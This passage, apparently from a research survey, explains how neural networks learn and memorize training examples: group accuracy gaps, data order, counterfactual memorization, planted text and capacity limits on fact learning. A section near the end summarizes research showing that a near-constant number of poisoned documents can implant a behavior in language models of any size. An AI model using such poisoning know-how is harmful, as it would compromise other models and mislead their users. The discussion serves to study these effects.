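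Suppose a network trained only on group A reaches 90% accuracy on new examples from A, and one trained only on group B reaches 80% on new examples from B, a gap of 10 points. If a single network trained on both groups reaches 89% on A and 77% on B, the gap is 12 points. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first, or 1.2. A factor above 1 means the accuracy gap is wider when the groups share a network.

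Bell and Sagun built test tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one, the easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to assign flowers and one of the hard categories to the first class and the other two categories to the second. Both groups had the same number of pictures and the same mix of labels. The network learned the easy group's training pictures much faster, but it eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly. On new pictures, it was still less accurate on the hard group, and this accuracy gap was wider than the one between networks trained on one group each.

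Over 30 such tasks, the amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a common image classifier. This means that about a sixth of the gap comes from sharing a network, and the rest would exist even if each group had its own. The factor was 0.84 for LeNet, a small early network, but LeNet may have been too weak to do well on either group. For ResNet-18, the factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1. It also fell towards 1 in wider networks. Much of the amplification therefore behaves like a temporary inequality during training.

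The same researchers trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces. The training data had the same number of pictures and the same distribution of ages for each racial group, as labeled by annotators. Accuracy was lowest for faces labeled Black. In all but one comparison, the gaps between this group and the others were larger than predicted from training on each group separately. Gaps relative to faces labeled white were smaller than predicted. When the researchers drew pictures from the Black group twice as often, its gaps narrowed.

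It is hard to predict which group a network will do worse on. Bell and Sagun used the distance between classes' average images to predict which pairs of classes a network would confuse, but this distance explained only about 6% of the variation. Groups of equal size can also still be unequal in other ways. For instance, the pictures in one group may vary more, so each has fewer similar pictures to reinforce it.

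### Word statistics in language models

A language model's training examples are tokens in context, and some contexts are much easier to use than others. Biderman and colleagues describe results by Michaelov and colleagues (2025) showing that very early in training, a model's predictions follow the overall frequency of single words, and soon afterwards the frequency of word pairs, then triples, and so on. The order is the same across model sizes and architectures.

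A model that has learned only how common each word is might predict "the" as the last word of "once upon a time". Once it has learned word pairs, it predicts a word that often follows "a", such as "few" or "new". Only after learning three-word sequences can it use "upon a" to predict "time". The token "time" has the same nominal weight as every other token throughout training, but its loss will probably not fall far until the model learns these sequences.

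Simple patterns also tend to be frequent. For example, "a" occurs far more often than "upon a". Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may prefer patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simplicity matters only because frequent patterns tend to be simple. This would fit the regression model, but it remains a conjecture. Separating the effects of frequency and simplicity would require data in which the complex patterns are the frequent ones.

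### Abrupt gains under a smooth average

The average loss usually falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly. If the model learns 100 equally important skills, each in a different hundredth of the training run, the average loss falls at a steady rate.

Plotting the loss of each example separately reveals some of these jumps, but a single example may need several skills. For *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra therefore split the change in each example's loss by direction of movement in parameter space. If a training step changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta$ and $b$ is a direction of length 1, the part of the change in $\ell_i$ due to movement along $b$ is roughly

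$$(b \cdot g_i)\,(b \cdot \Delta\theta).$$

The sum of these parts over a full set of perpendicular directions is the dot product from the single-step analysis. The method, called POLCA, uses only directions in which the average loss curves steeply at some point in training, and adds a correction for the curvature. It then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

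Splitting the change in an example's loss by direction can show progress that isn't visible in the total. If movement along one direction lowers the loss by 0.3 while movement along another raises it by 0.3, the example's loss curve is flat.

To test POLCA, the researchers trained a small language model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position, such as the hundreds or the tens. Grouping by POLCA curves also picked out the tokens that required carrying a digit. The method also found groups in English text that the researchers could interpret.

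A breakthrough is formally defined as the point where a curve accelerates most. This is weaker than the name suggests, because every curve has such a point, however gentle. A breakthrough counts as hidden if, on average over a group of examples, this point falls in the flat part of the overall loss curve. The better evidence for separate skills is that the method recovered carrying, which the researchers knew was part of the task but had not specified in the method.

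### Whether models retain late data better

*Pythia* (2023) studied a family of open language models trained on public data in a known order, and found that memorized sequences were spread evenly over the training run. It counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its opening tokens, continued it exactly. The number of these sequences per batch fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at a constant average rate. The paper concluded that training order had little effect, although one might expect a finished model to remember the last examples best because each training step partly overwrites earlier ones.

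Two later studies reached the opposite conclusion with more sensitive measures. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) estimated how much training on a batch improved the Pythia models' predictions of that batch. The improvement right after training on a batch was larger for early batches than for late ones, but at the end of the run the models remembered the final batches best. Both findings can hold because the effect of an early batch has more time to fade.

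Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested for a rank correlation between the order in which a model saw its training sequences and how well it predicts them. The evidence for a correlation was much stronger in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters than in models with 1.4 billion or fewer. They also trained a model for ten epochs on short children's stories, in a new order each time. Traces of one epoch's order generally remained strong for at least three more epochs, even though the model saw every story again in each one. The tests reported p-values, which measure how confidently one can detect an effect, and used tens of thousands of sequences, so even a very small preference for recent data could produce a very low p-value.

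Exact recitation is a poor way to detect such a preference, because a sequence counts only if the model reproduces it word for word, which is a high threshold. Recited text also often has no single date. According to Biderman and colleagues, models generally need substantial repetition to memorize a passage word for word, and apparent exceptions are often templates that the model can reconstruct. Repetition does not fully explain memorization, though. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) followed the largest Pythia model through training and found that the number of memorized sequences kept growing while the proportion that were heavily duplicated fell.

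*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured retention by running the finished model on all its training batches in their original order. If the model retained every batch equally well, its loss would be the same on each. Across the batches, the loss instead fell to a minimum and then rose, and the batches with the lowest loss often came well before the end of training.

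Their explanation starts from AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that most developers use for language models. At each step $i$, weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction $\eta_i\lambda$, where $\eta_i$ is the step size, or learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Earlier updates shrink along with the parameters. The finished parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update $i$ has the coefficient

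$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j>i} (1 - \eta_j\lambda).$$

A late update has had less time to shrink, but developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes late updates small from the start. The table compares three schedules, assuming the product of the highest learning rate, $\lambda$ and the number of steps is 10. Each column gives the coefficients as percentages of the largest.

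| Share of training completed | Constant learning rate | Steady decline to zero | Drop to 1% after 70% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 31% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 75% | 14% |
| Just under 70% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 37% | 50% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The last batch has the most influence on the final model if the learning rate is constant, but none if the rate declines steadily to zero. When each example appears only once, the learning rate at that step works like a second weight on the example, one that does not appear in the formula for the average loss.

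The coefficients overstate the influence of early batches, because the other parameters change later in training and an early update may no longer help with the batch it came from. Bergsma and colleagues corrected for this with a factor that grows over training. They fitted the factor on models with 111 million parameters and used it to predict the shape of the curves for models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. The correlations between predicted and measured curves were about 0.98.

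Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether the valley is a good place to put valuable data. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters each on the same 50 billion tokens, a tenth of which came from a mixture rich in computer code, and varied only when the models saw this tenth. With a learning rate that dropped sharply after 70% of training, the model that saw the code-rich data just before the drop predicted new code-rich text best. The same reasoning may explain why extra training on mathematics problems at the end helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues calculated that the larger model had only about three training steps for these problems, with a learning rate close to zero.

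Whether late data have an advantage depends on the optimizer settings and on how one measures retention. The valley was also shallower in models trained on more tokens per parameter, so position should matter less for small models with very large training sets.

The order in which a model sees its training data can leave traces in the model even after it has trained on all the data equally. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions about people with made-up names, one set after another. A simple linear classifier using the model's internal activations could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together. The classifier could still distinguish the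 two sets with 63% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Differences in loss or in the model's confidence did not explain this result. The trace of the original order may have persisted because nothing in the training loss favored removing it.

### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

All of these records describe examples after a model has trained on them. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to predict before fine-tuning which sequences a model would memorize. They fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

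For each sequence, the researchers measured the original model's loss and how much a single training step on that sequence alone lowered it. They undid the step before testing the next sequence. They also recorded the length of the gradient, how evenly the loss was spread over the tokens, and how much an ordinary compression program could shorten the text. They trained a classifier on one fine-tuning run to relate these features to memorization, then used it to predict whether other sequences would be memorized.

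With Pythia-1.4B, the predictions scored between 0.900 and 0.999 on six kinds of text. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen memorized sequence above a randomly chosen unmemorized one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier with a high score can still raise many false alarms when memorization is rare. On FineWeb, a collection of web pages, the model memorized 0.015% of sequences. Of the 0.1% that the classifier ranked highest, about 6% were memorized. That is roughly 380 times the base rate, but most of these top-ranked sequences were still false alarms.

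For a small step, the loss drop that Borkar and colleagues measured corresponds to the $j = i$ term in the formula for one training step, which is the sequence's effect on itself. To see how the drop relates to memorization, they compared each sequence with others that had a similar starting loss. They called a drop fast if it was in the largest quarter and slow if it was in the smallest. They put sequences with a starting loss below 0.1 in a separate category. The table shows how the sequences that Qwen-2.5 1.5B memorized were distributed across these categories.

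| Text | Low starting loss | Fast drop | Moderate drop | Slow drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 16% | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| The Stack (computer code) | 25% | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 11% | 27% | 38% | 24% |

Excluding the first category, 71% of the memorized web sequences had a fast drop, compared with about 25% if the size of the drop were unrelated to memorization. The figure for chatbot conversations was 30%, so for them the size of the first drop is a poor predictor of memorization.

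The drop in a sequence's loss does not include the effect of training on other sequences. Borkar and colleagues matched memorized sequences with unmemorized ones that had about the same starting loss and drop, and counted how often short stretches of each sequence occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among mathematical web pages with a fast drop, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for unmemorized ones. Among conversations with a slow drop, the medians were 5,600 and 84. Emails were an exception when the researchers counted stretches of 8 tokens, but not stretches of 32. One would expect this pattern if the effects of training on overlapping text add up, but the researchers did not test this by adding or removing such text.

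For code, removing the tenth of sequences that the classifier ranked highest from the fine-tuning data cut the share of memorized sequences from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random tenth left it at 3.65%. The model's performance on standard benchmarks changed little. The predictions therefore held in a new run, but the result is weaker evidence about causes, since a model is unlikely to memorize text that is no longer in its fine-tuning data.

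As with image classifiers, the results were largely consistent across models. A classifier trained on one family of models and tested on another scored 0.924 on average. When Qwen models of different sizes were trained on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the 0.5-billion-parameter model memorized, along with many others. Similarly, ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet learned, then learned more.

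Memorization during pretraining is harder to predict. Biderman and colleagues list it as an open problem to predict, without fully training a large model, which sequences it will memorize. Partly trained versions of the same model have been better predictors than fully trained smaller models.

### Measures that disagree about the same strings

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue that measures based on recitation do not distinguish memorization from learning. A model that can count may recite the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without having memorized any text that contains them. They propose a measure called contextual memorization, which compares the model's loss on a string with a baseline, the lowest loss it would ever reach on that string if it trained on everything else. Memorization begins when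 the model's loss falls below the baseline, and the score is the difference divided by the baseline.

Suppose the model has a loss of 0.1 on string A and would have reached 0.1 without training on it. Its loss on string B is 0.3, and would have been 0.6 without training on B. A measure that counts any loss below 0.2 as memorization identifies A but misses B. Contextual memorization gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5.

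The researchers applied both kinds of measure to the same training runs. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on a set of strings generated from an artificial grammar, in which one string was frequent, another less so and a third rare. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the model memorized the frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The contextual measure reversed this order. Frequent strings in this grammar share more of their structure with other strings, so the model could predict them well without training on them, and its loss on them had to fall further to count as memorization. Counterfactual memorization, which compares the losses with and without training on a string at the same epoch, also reversed the order. The measures also gave different starting points for memorization in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

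The Pythia developers and Borkar and colleagues both used exact recitation to test for memorization. Excluding sequences that a model could complete before fine-tuning removes some of the text it can predict without memorizing. It does not remove text that the model learns to predict from other fine-tuning examples, and much of the repeated text that predicts memorization could be of this kind.

The choice of measure can reverse how adding data appears to affect memorization. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, more strings fell below the fixed threshold, which looks like more memorization. But contextual memorization decreased, because the model had learned the grammar better and depended less on having seen any particular string.

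## Experiments that add or remove training examples

Contextual memorization compares two losses, and a single training run can provide only one of them. Rare texts also tend to be oddly formatted or unlike the rest of the data, so if a model learns them late, any of these properties could be the reason. To separate the causes, researchers train models on datasets that differ only in the examples under study. They need many such models or many such examples, because even runs on identical data give different results when the starting parameters or batch order change.

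### Counterfactual memorization

The counterfactual memorization of an example is the average accuracy on it of models that trained on it, minus the average accuracy of models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \notin S].$$

The averages run over random training sets $S$ and the randomness of training. If 95% of the networks trained on a picture label it correctly, and 20% of the networks trained without it do, its score is 0.75. A typical picture that nearly every network labels correctly either way scores about 0.

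Measuring this by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 trained on any given picture and 1,200 did not, so the same networks could be used to score every picture. Their error bound puts the typical error of a score at no more than about 0.035. The scores apply to a training set 30% smaller than the original, which has fewer similar pictures to help a network learn each one.

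In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures scored above 0.25, and in ImageNet about 32% scored at least 0.3. These high-scoring pictures were a mixture of atypical and mislabeled ones. Retraining on ImageNet without the high-scoring 32% lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when a random 32% was removed. By contrast, removing rarely forgotten pictures lowers accuracy only slightly.

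As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on each random subset. Only 38 pictures then scored above 0.25. The frozen layers had already trained on every picture, including those left out of each subset. The researchers concluded that most memorization takes place before the last layer.

The same subtraction measures how much a training picture affects accuracy on a test picture. In CIFAR-100, the researchers found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test pictures, 774 of which had only one such training picture. The researchers then retrained networks without the training pictures in these pairs, removing at most about 2% of the training set.

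| Training data | Accuracy on all test pictures | Accuracy on the 888 influenced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| Without the influential pictures | 73.5% | 45.4% |

The influenced pictures account for almost all of the overall loss in accuracy. Some of this influence comes from how people collected the photographs. Pairs with effects above 40 points were nearly always near-duplicates or pictures from the same session, but they made up less than a fifth of the pairs.

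### Why it can pay to fit rare examples

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may need to memorize to do well on new data, although textbooks usually treat memorization as the opposite of generalization. His theory treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, with a few common kinds and a long tail of rare ones, and assumes that a model cannot classify a kind it has never seen.

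Suppose there are 2,000 rare kinds, each making up one ten-thousandth of all pictures, and the training set has 10,000 pictures. About 740 of these kinds will then appear exactly once. Together these 740 kinds make up 7.4% of new pictures, and a network that does not fit the lone examples will probably get those pictures wrong. Some lone examples will be mislabeled or meaningless, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from useful ones. Fitting a mislabeled picture does little harm, since it affects only the few new pictures that resemble it. So it is best to fit all the lone examples, as long as wrong labels are not too common.

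The pairs in CIFAR-100 fit this theory well, because most of the influenced test pictures each depended on a single training picture. But according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorizing wrong labels may hurt performance when there are many of them, and it is unclear how far the formal results apply to typical datasets. The benefit may also extend beyond near neighbors of the rare example, because *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization can help models handle combinations of rare features.

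The theory explains why fitting rare examples can be useful, but not why training does it. Fitting an example lowers the training loss whether or not it is useful. Feldman and Zhang suggest that by tuning their methods for accuracy on new data, developers have in effect selected methods that memorize. They also warn that limiting memorization will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups.

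In language models, the hardest examples are not the most memorized. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. They scored memorization of a document as the difference in accuracy between models that trained on it and models that did not, where accuracy is the share of tokens the model's top guess got right. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about stock options, one of many written from the same template, scored 0.04, because models could predict it from the others. Some very hard texts, such as badly formatted ones, also scored low, because even the models that trained on them could not predict them. A low score can therefore mean that training on the example was unnecessary or that the model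 failed to learn it. The models trained for 60 epochs and began to overfit after about five, so the scores may differ in size for models that see most text once.

### Planting text in a language model's training data

The models in that experiment had only 112 million parameters. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so researchers use a single run and choose at random which of many texts to add to its data and how often. They use the texts they leave out for comparison. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten such experiments in a single run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing 1.8% of its data. They reproduced results from five earlier studies and found negligible interaction between the experiments. The model also completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word, though none had appeared word for word in its training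 data. Deleting every exact copy of a text therefore does not always prevent a model from reciting it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, keeping the developers' batches and their order but replacing about 0.2% of the text chunks. For the new text, they flipped a coin to choose one document from each of 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how well the model already predicted them. The effect of training on a document is how much better the new model predicts it than the developers' model does, minus the same difference for the other document in the pair.

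Training on a document once made its average token about 2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The effect on research papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from a gain of 0.023 in log probability per token with one copy to 0.726 with 32.

Most of the inserted text came from research papers, and the model also improved on the papers left out, by 0.042 per token. On inserted papers it improved by a further 0.023, so nearly two thirds of the improvement on an inserted paper came from other papers. That part corresponds to the terms with $j \neq i$ in the formula for a single training step, added up over many steps. Without held-out partners, a comparison of the two models would have made the whole gain look like an effect of the paper's own presence in the data.

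Banaei and colleagues also followed the effect of each document through the run, in which the learning rate fell steadily to zero.

| When the document appeared | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 steps | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 (of about 24,000) | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

Examples seen early in the run were trained on at a higher learning rate but had more time to be forgotten. These two effects almost cancelled, so someone who tested only the finished model might have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

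They need not cancel under another schedule. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six models with a billion parameters each, planting text in a different part of the run for each model. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained with the copies spread over the whole run.

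The main Hubble models come in pairs, with one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions added. Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each text to add, from 0 to 256. Models with 8 billion parameters memorized texts after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. The researchers also trained models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same added texts. On nearly every test, the same number of copies produced weaker memorization in the larger corpus, an effect they call dilution. In a larger corpus, the copies are a smaller share of the data and lie further apart, so this comparison cannot show whether the model forgot the text between copies or other text competed with it.

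Training on just one copy of test questions from three benchmarks raised models' accuracy on those questions, but training on some questions from a benchmark hardly helped with the rest. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, it made models worse at questions they had not seen.

Forgetting between exposures could explain why models never learn some rare facts. Chang and colleagues found that the share of a gain that OLMo retained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. For example, if 80% remains after 10 steps and 60% after 100, then 40% remains after 1,000 and nothing after 100,000. A model that saw a fact less than once every 100,000 steps would then lose the whole gain before the next exposure and never learn the fact, however long training lasted. The researchers call this maximum interval the learnability threshold.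 The threshold remains a hypothesis because they extrapolated the curves to find where the gain would vanish. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter, even when measured in tokens.

### Rare facts and limited capacity

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model failed to learn some facts even after thousands of exposures, which they attribute to limited capacity. They trained it on web text mixed with templated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and counted the fact as memorized if the model completed the sentence exactly.

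Every token had the same nominal weight, so the biographies' share of the tokens was also their share of the total weight. The researchers varied this share across three training runs of a 70-million-parameter model, but in each run the model saw each of 320,000 biographies about 400 times.

| Biographies' share of tokens | Tokens in the run | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.5% |
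| 40% | 32 billion | 40% |
| 80% | 16 billion | 87% |

Random guessing would get 0.4%. The model was large enough to store most of the biographies, as the last row shows, but with a share of 20% it learned essentially none. Extending that run to 512 billion tokens, or about 3,000 exposures per biography, made no difference.

Recall rose abruptly as the share increased. In runs of 32 billion tokens, the same model recalled less than 1% of the facts when the share was 25%, 7% when it was 30% and 58% when it was 45%. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. When the share was fixed and the model was made larger, recall likewise stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly to above 60%.

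The proposed explanation treats a trained model as an ideal learner that can store at most $M$ bits about its data and uses them to make the average loss as low as possible. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the data, $p$ the frequency with which each fact comes up within the biographies, and $F(M)$ the lowest loss on web text that a learner can reach with $M$ bits. Using one more bit for facts lowers the average loss by $rp$. Using it for web text lowers the average loss by $(1-r)$ times the slope of $F$, taken as a positive number. The learner should therefore store facts only if

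$$rp > (1-r)\,\bigl(-F'(M)\bigr).$$

Each additional unit of capacity that a model uses for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. Each unit used for the facts in the biographies lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored all of them. Suppose that successive units used for web text lower the average loss by 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, while each of the four units needed for the biographies lowers it by 2.5. A model with three units uses them all for web text and learns none of the facts. A model with seven units uses three for web text and four for the biographies, so it learns every fact.

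Learning is unequal here even at the optimum, because of the equally weighted loss, the data and the capacity limit. Any model that minimizes this loss within that limit has to leave the facts out as long as each bit of capacity reduces the loss more when used for web text. A better optimizer or a longer run would not change that, but a larger model, a different data mixture or different loss weights would.

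Other parts of the result do not follow from the loss. The theorem describes a perfect learner, and only experiments can show how closely a real network resembles one. The theorem also does not cover training time. As the biographies' share fell, the number of steps needed to recall 40% of the facts rose faster than a power law. At a share of 25%, it was more than 2.9 times the number predicted by a power law fitted to higher shares. At some shares the model can therefore learn the facts, but only very slowly, which is inequality along the training path. Slow learning might also explain the failures at lower shares, and no finite run can completely rule this out.

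The learnability threshold could also explain the failures. If forgetting between exposures caused them, smaller batches should have made them worse. Gu and colleagues found similar results with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, and recall was slightly higher with smaller batches. This favors the capacity explanation, although they tested a much narrower range of batch sizes than Chang and colleagues did.

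The theory also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, a fact must make up at least a share

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

of the training data for the model to learn it. To test this, the researchers made some groups of biographies more frequent than others and found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80% in models of different sizes. The threshold fell with model size to the power 1.15. The theory predicted 1.28, based on a separate measurement of $\alpha$ from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model twice as large can learn facts that are a little less than half as frequent, and one ten times as large can learn facts about a fourteenth as frequent.

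The evidence for real facts is less precise. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often facts appear in training data, and found that larger models generally knew facts that were less popular. When they used a line fitted to this relationship to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

Models also showed sudden thresholds on two small reasoning tasks, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers. They solved new problems, so they had learned a procedure rather than just memorized answers. The capacity explanation seems less natural here, since a rule for finding the largest number should take few bits to store and help on every problem. Slow learning may matter more in these tasks.

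The researchers tested two remedies that make each fact more frequent without increasing the biographies' share of the data. The first is to discard some biographies at random. The table shows the results for the model with 410 million parameters, starting from 1.28 million biographies, with biographies making up 20% of the data. Recall is measured over all the original biographies, including the discarded ones.

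| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The model learned far more facts from half of the biographies than from all of them. Below the threshold, discarding more biographies only reduces the number of facts the model can learn.

The second remedy is to add very short versions of the same facts, with just a name, a birth date and an occupation. On Wikipedia biographies, adding short versions equal to 10% of the original tokens increased the number of facts learned fourfold, and adding 30% increased it twentyfold. Both remedies still weight every token equally, but they give each fact more weight because it takes up fewer tokens or competes with fewer other facts.

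The composition of the training data can affect the course of learning as well as its result. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the data's composition determined which of three phases appeared, and when, as models learned to compare two entities.

### When a few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that roughly the same number of planted documents can change a model's behavior regardless of corpus size. That number had similar effects on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. This appears to conflict with the dilution seen in the Hubble models and with a threshold that depends on a fact's share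 of the data.

Accounting for model size removes much of the conflict. In the main comparison, the corpus grew in proportion to the number of parameters, $M$. If the threshold share falls as $M^{-1.15}$, the number of appearances needed then falls only as $M^{-0.15}$, a drop of a little over a third between the smallest and largest of these models. A nearly constant number is therefore about what the power law predicts when models and datasets grow together.

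It does not explain the results for models of the same size. If the documents had to make up a fixed share of the training data, doubling the amount of ordinary text should double the number needed, but Souly and colleagues found that the amount of ordinary text made little difference for these models too.

The content of the planted documents may explain the rest. They all teach the same behavior, so any capacity the model uses for it lowers the loss on every one of them, whereas capacity used to store one invented person's employer helps only when that person comes up. A few hundred documents that teach one behavior can therefore lower the loss much more per bit of capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies with separate facts. Training on ordinary text may also have little effect on a behavior that applies only in unusual circumstances, which would leave more of it intact between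 exposures, although further training on ordinary text did gradually weaken the behavior.

How often an example appears is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A single picture in CIFAR-100 can determine whether a network recognizes a similar one, because the network can't learn the same thing from any other picture. Adding one more article that follows a common template has almost no effect, because the model can already learn the template from the others. No other documents contained the facts in the invented biographies, but the model could lower its average loss more by using its capacity for web text. A direct test would add the same number of documents to two otherwise identical training runs, with all the documents showing the same pattern in the first run and each stating a separate fact in the second.

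## Measurements of how examples' gradients help or oppose each other

The sign of the dot product between two examples' gradients determines whether a small training step on one helps or hurts the other. A million examples form about half a trillion pairs, and the gradients change at every step, so nobody records all the products. Researchers instead average over many pairs, search for extreme cases, or follow a few chosen examples.

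### How many examples one example helps

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, took the average. They call gradients coherent when they point in similar directions, and they measure the coherence of $m$ examples as

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar g \cdot \bar g}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i \cdot g_i},$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient. The numerator is proportional to the drop in average loss when all the examples share one small step. The denominator is proportional to the drop there would be if each example could have a step of its own. Multiplying $\alpha$ by $m$ gives the number of examples that an average example helps, counting itself. This number is $m$ if all the gradients are identical, 1 if they are all perpendicular, and 0 where the mean gradient is zero.

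For the gradients $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ from the single-step calculation, $m\alpha$ is exactly 1, the same as for three unrelated examples. The first two help each other, but the third opposes both by just enough to cancel that help. A value near 1 can therefore occur either when examples do not interact or when their helpful and harmful effects cancel out.

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured coherence on samples of 50,000 photographs. The average photograph helped about 40 others at the peak, a few epochs into training, and about 20 while most of the drop in loss took place. By the end, the number was back to about 1. When they replaced the photographs with random noise, the number usually stayed below 5. The network fitted both training sets almost perfectly, but it had to fit the noise images nearly one at a time, and what it learned from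 them didn't help on new images.

AlexNet's result was less clear, since its coherence on noise also reached 40. In its first layer, however, the gradients of different noise images were close to perpendicular. That layer seems to distinguish the images, while the later layers receive similar gradients from all of them. For this reason, Chatterjee and Zielinski call the average over a whole network a "blunt instrument".

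### Easy and hard photographs

Coherence could explain why networks learn some photographs first. To find those photographs, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained eight ResNet-50 networks until each reached 50% accuracy on its training data, then counted how many networks misclassified each photograph. Of the roughly 1.28 million photographs, all eight networks classified 252,186 correctly, and all eight misclassified 248,551. The researchers built Easy ImageNet from photographs that at most three networks had misclassified, and Hard ImageNet from those that at least five had misclassified. Each dataset had 500,000 training photographs and 50,000 test photographs.

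Coherence was much higher when a new network trained on the easy set than when one trained on the hard set. The network trained on the easy set classified 71% of new easy photographs correctly, compared with 17% for the one trained on the hard set. This suggests that the hard photographs were not just borderline cases, because a network that had learned to separate borderline cases should also classify easy ones well.

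The easy photographs might also have had some property, such as larger gradients, that makes each one quick to learn on its own. To test this, the researchers trained AlexNet on one photograph at a time. It needed an average of 43 steps for photographs that all eight networks had got right and 41 for those that all eight had missed. With 500 photographs of each kind, the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that a photograph's difficulty comes only from its relation to the rest of the training set. The test is too weak to show this, because a network trained on one example can fit it by giving the same answer to every input, without needing to recognize what the photograph shows.

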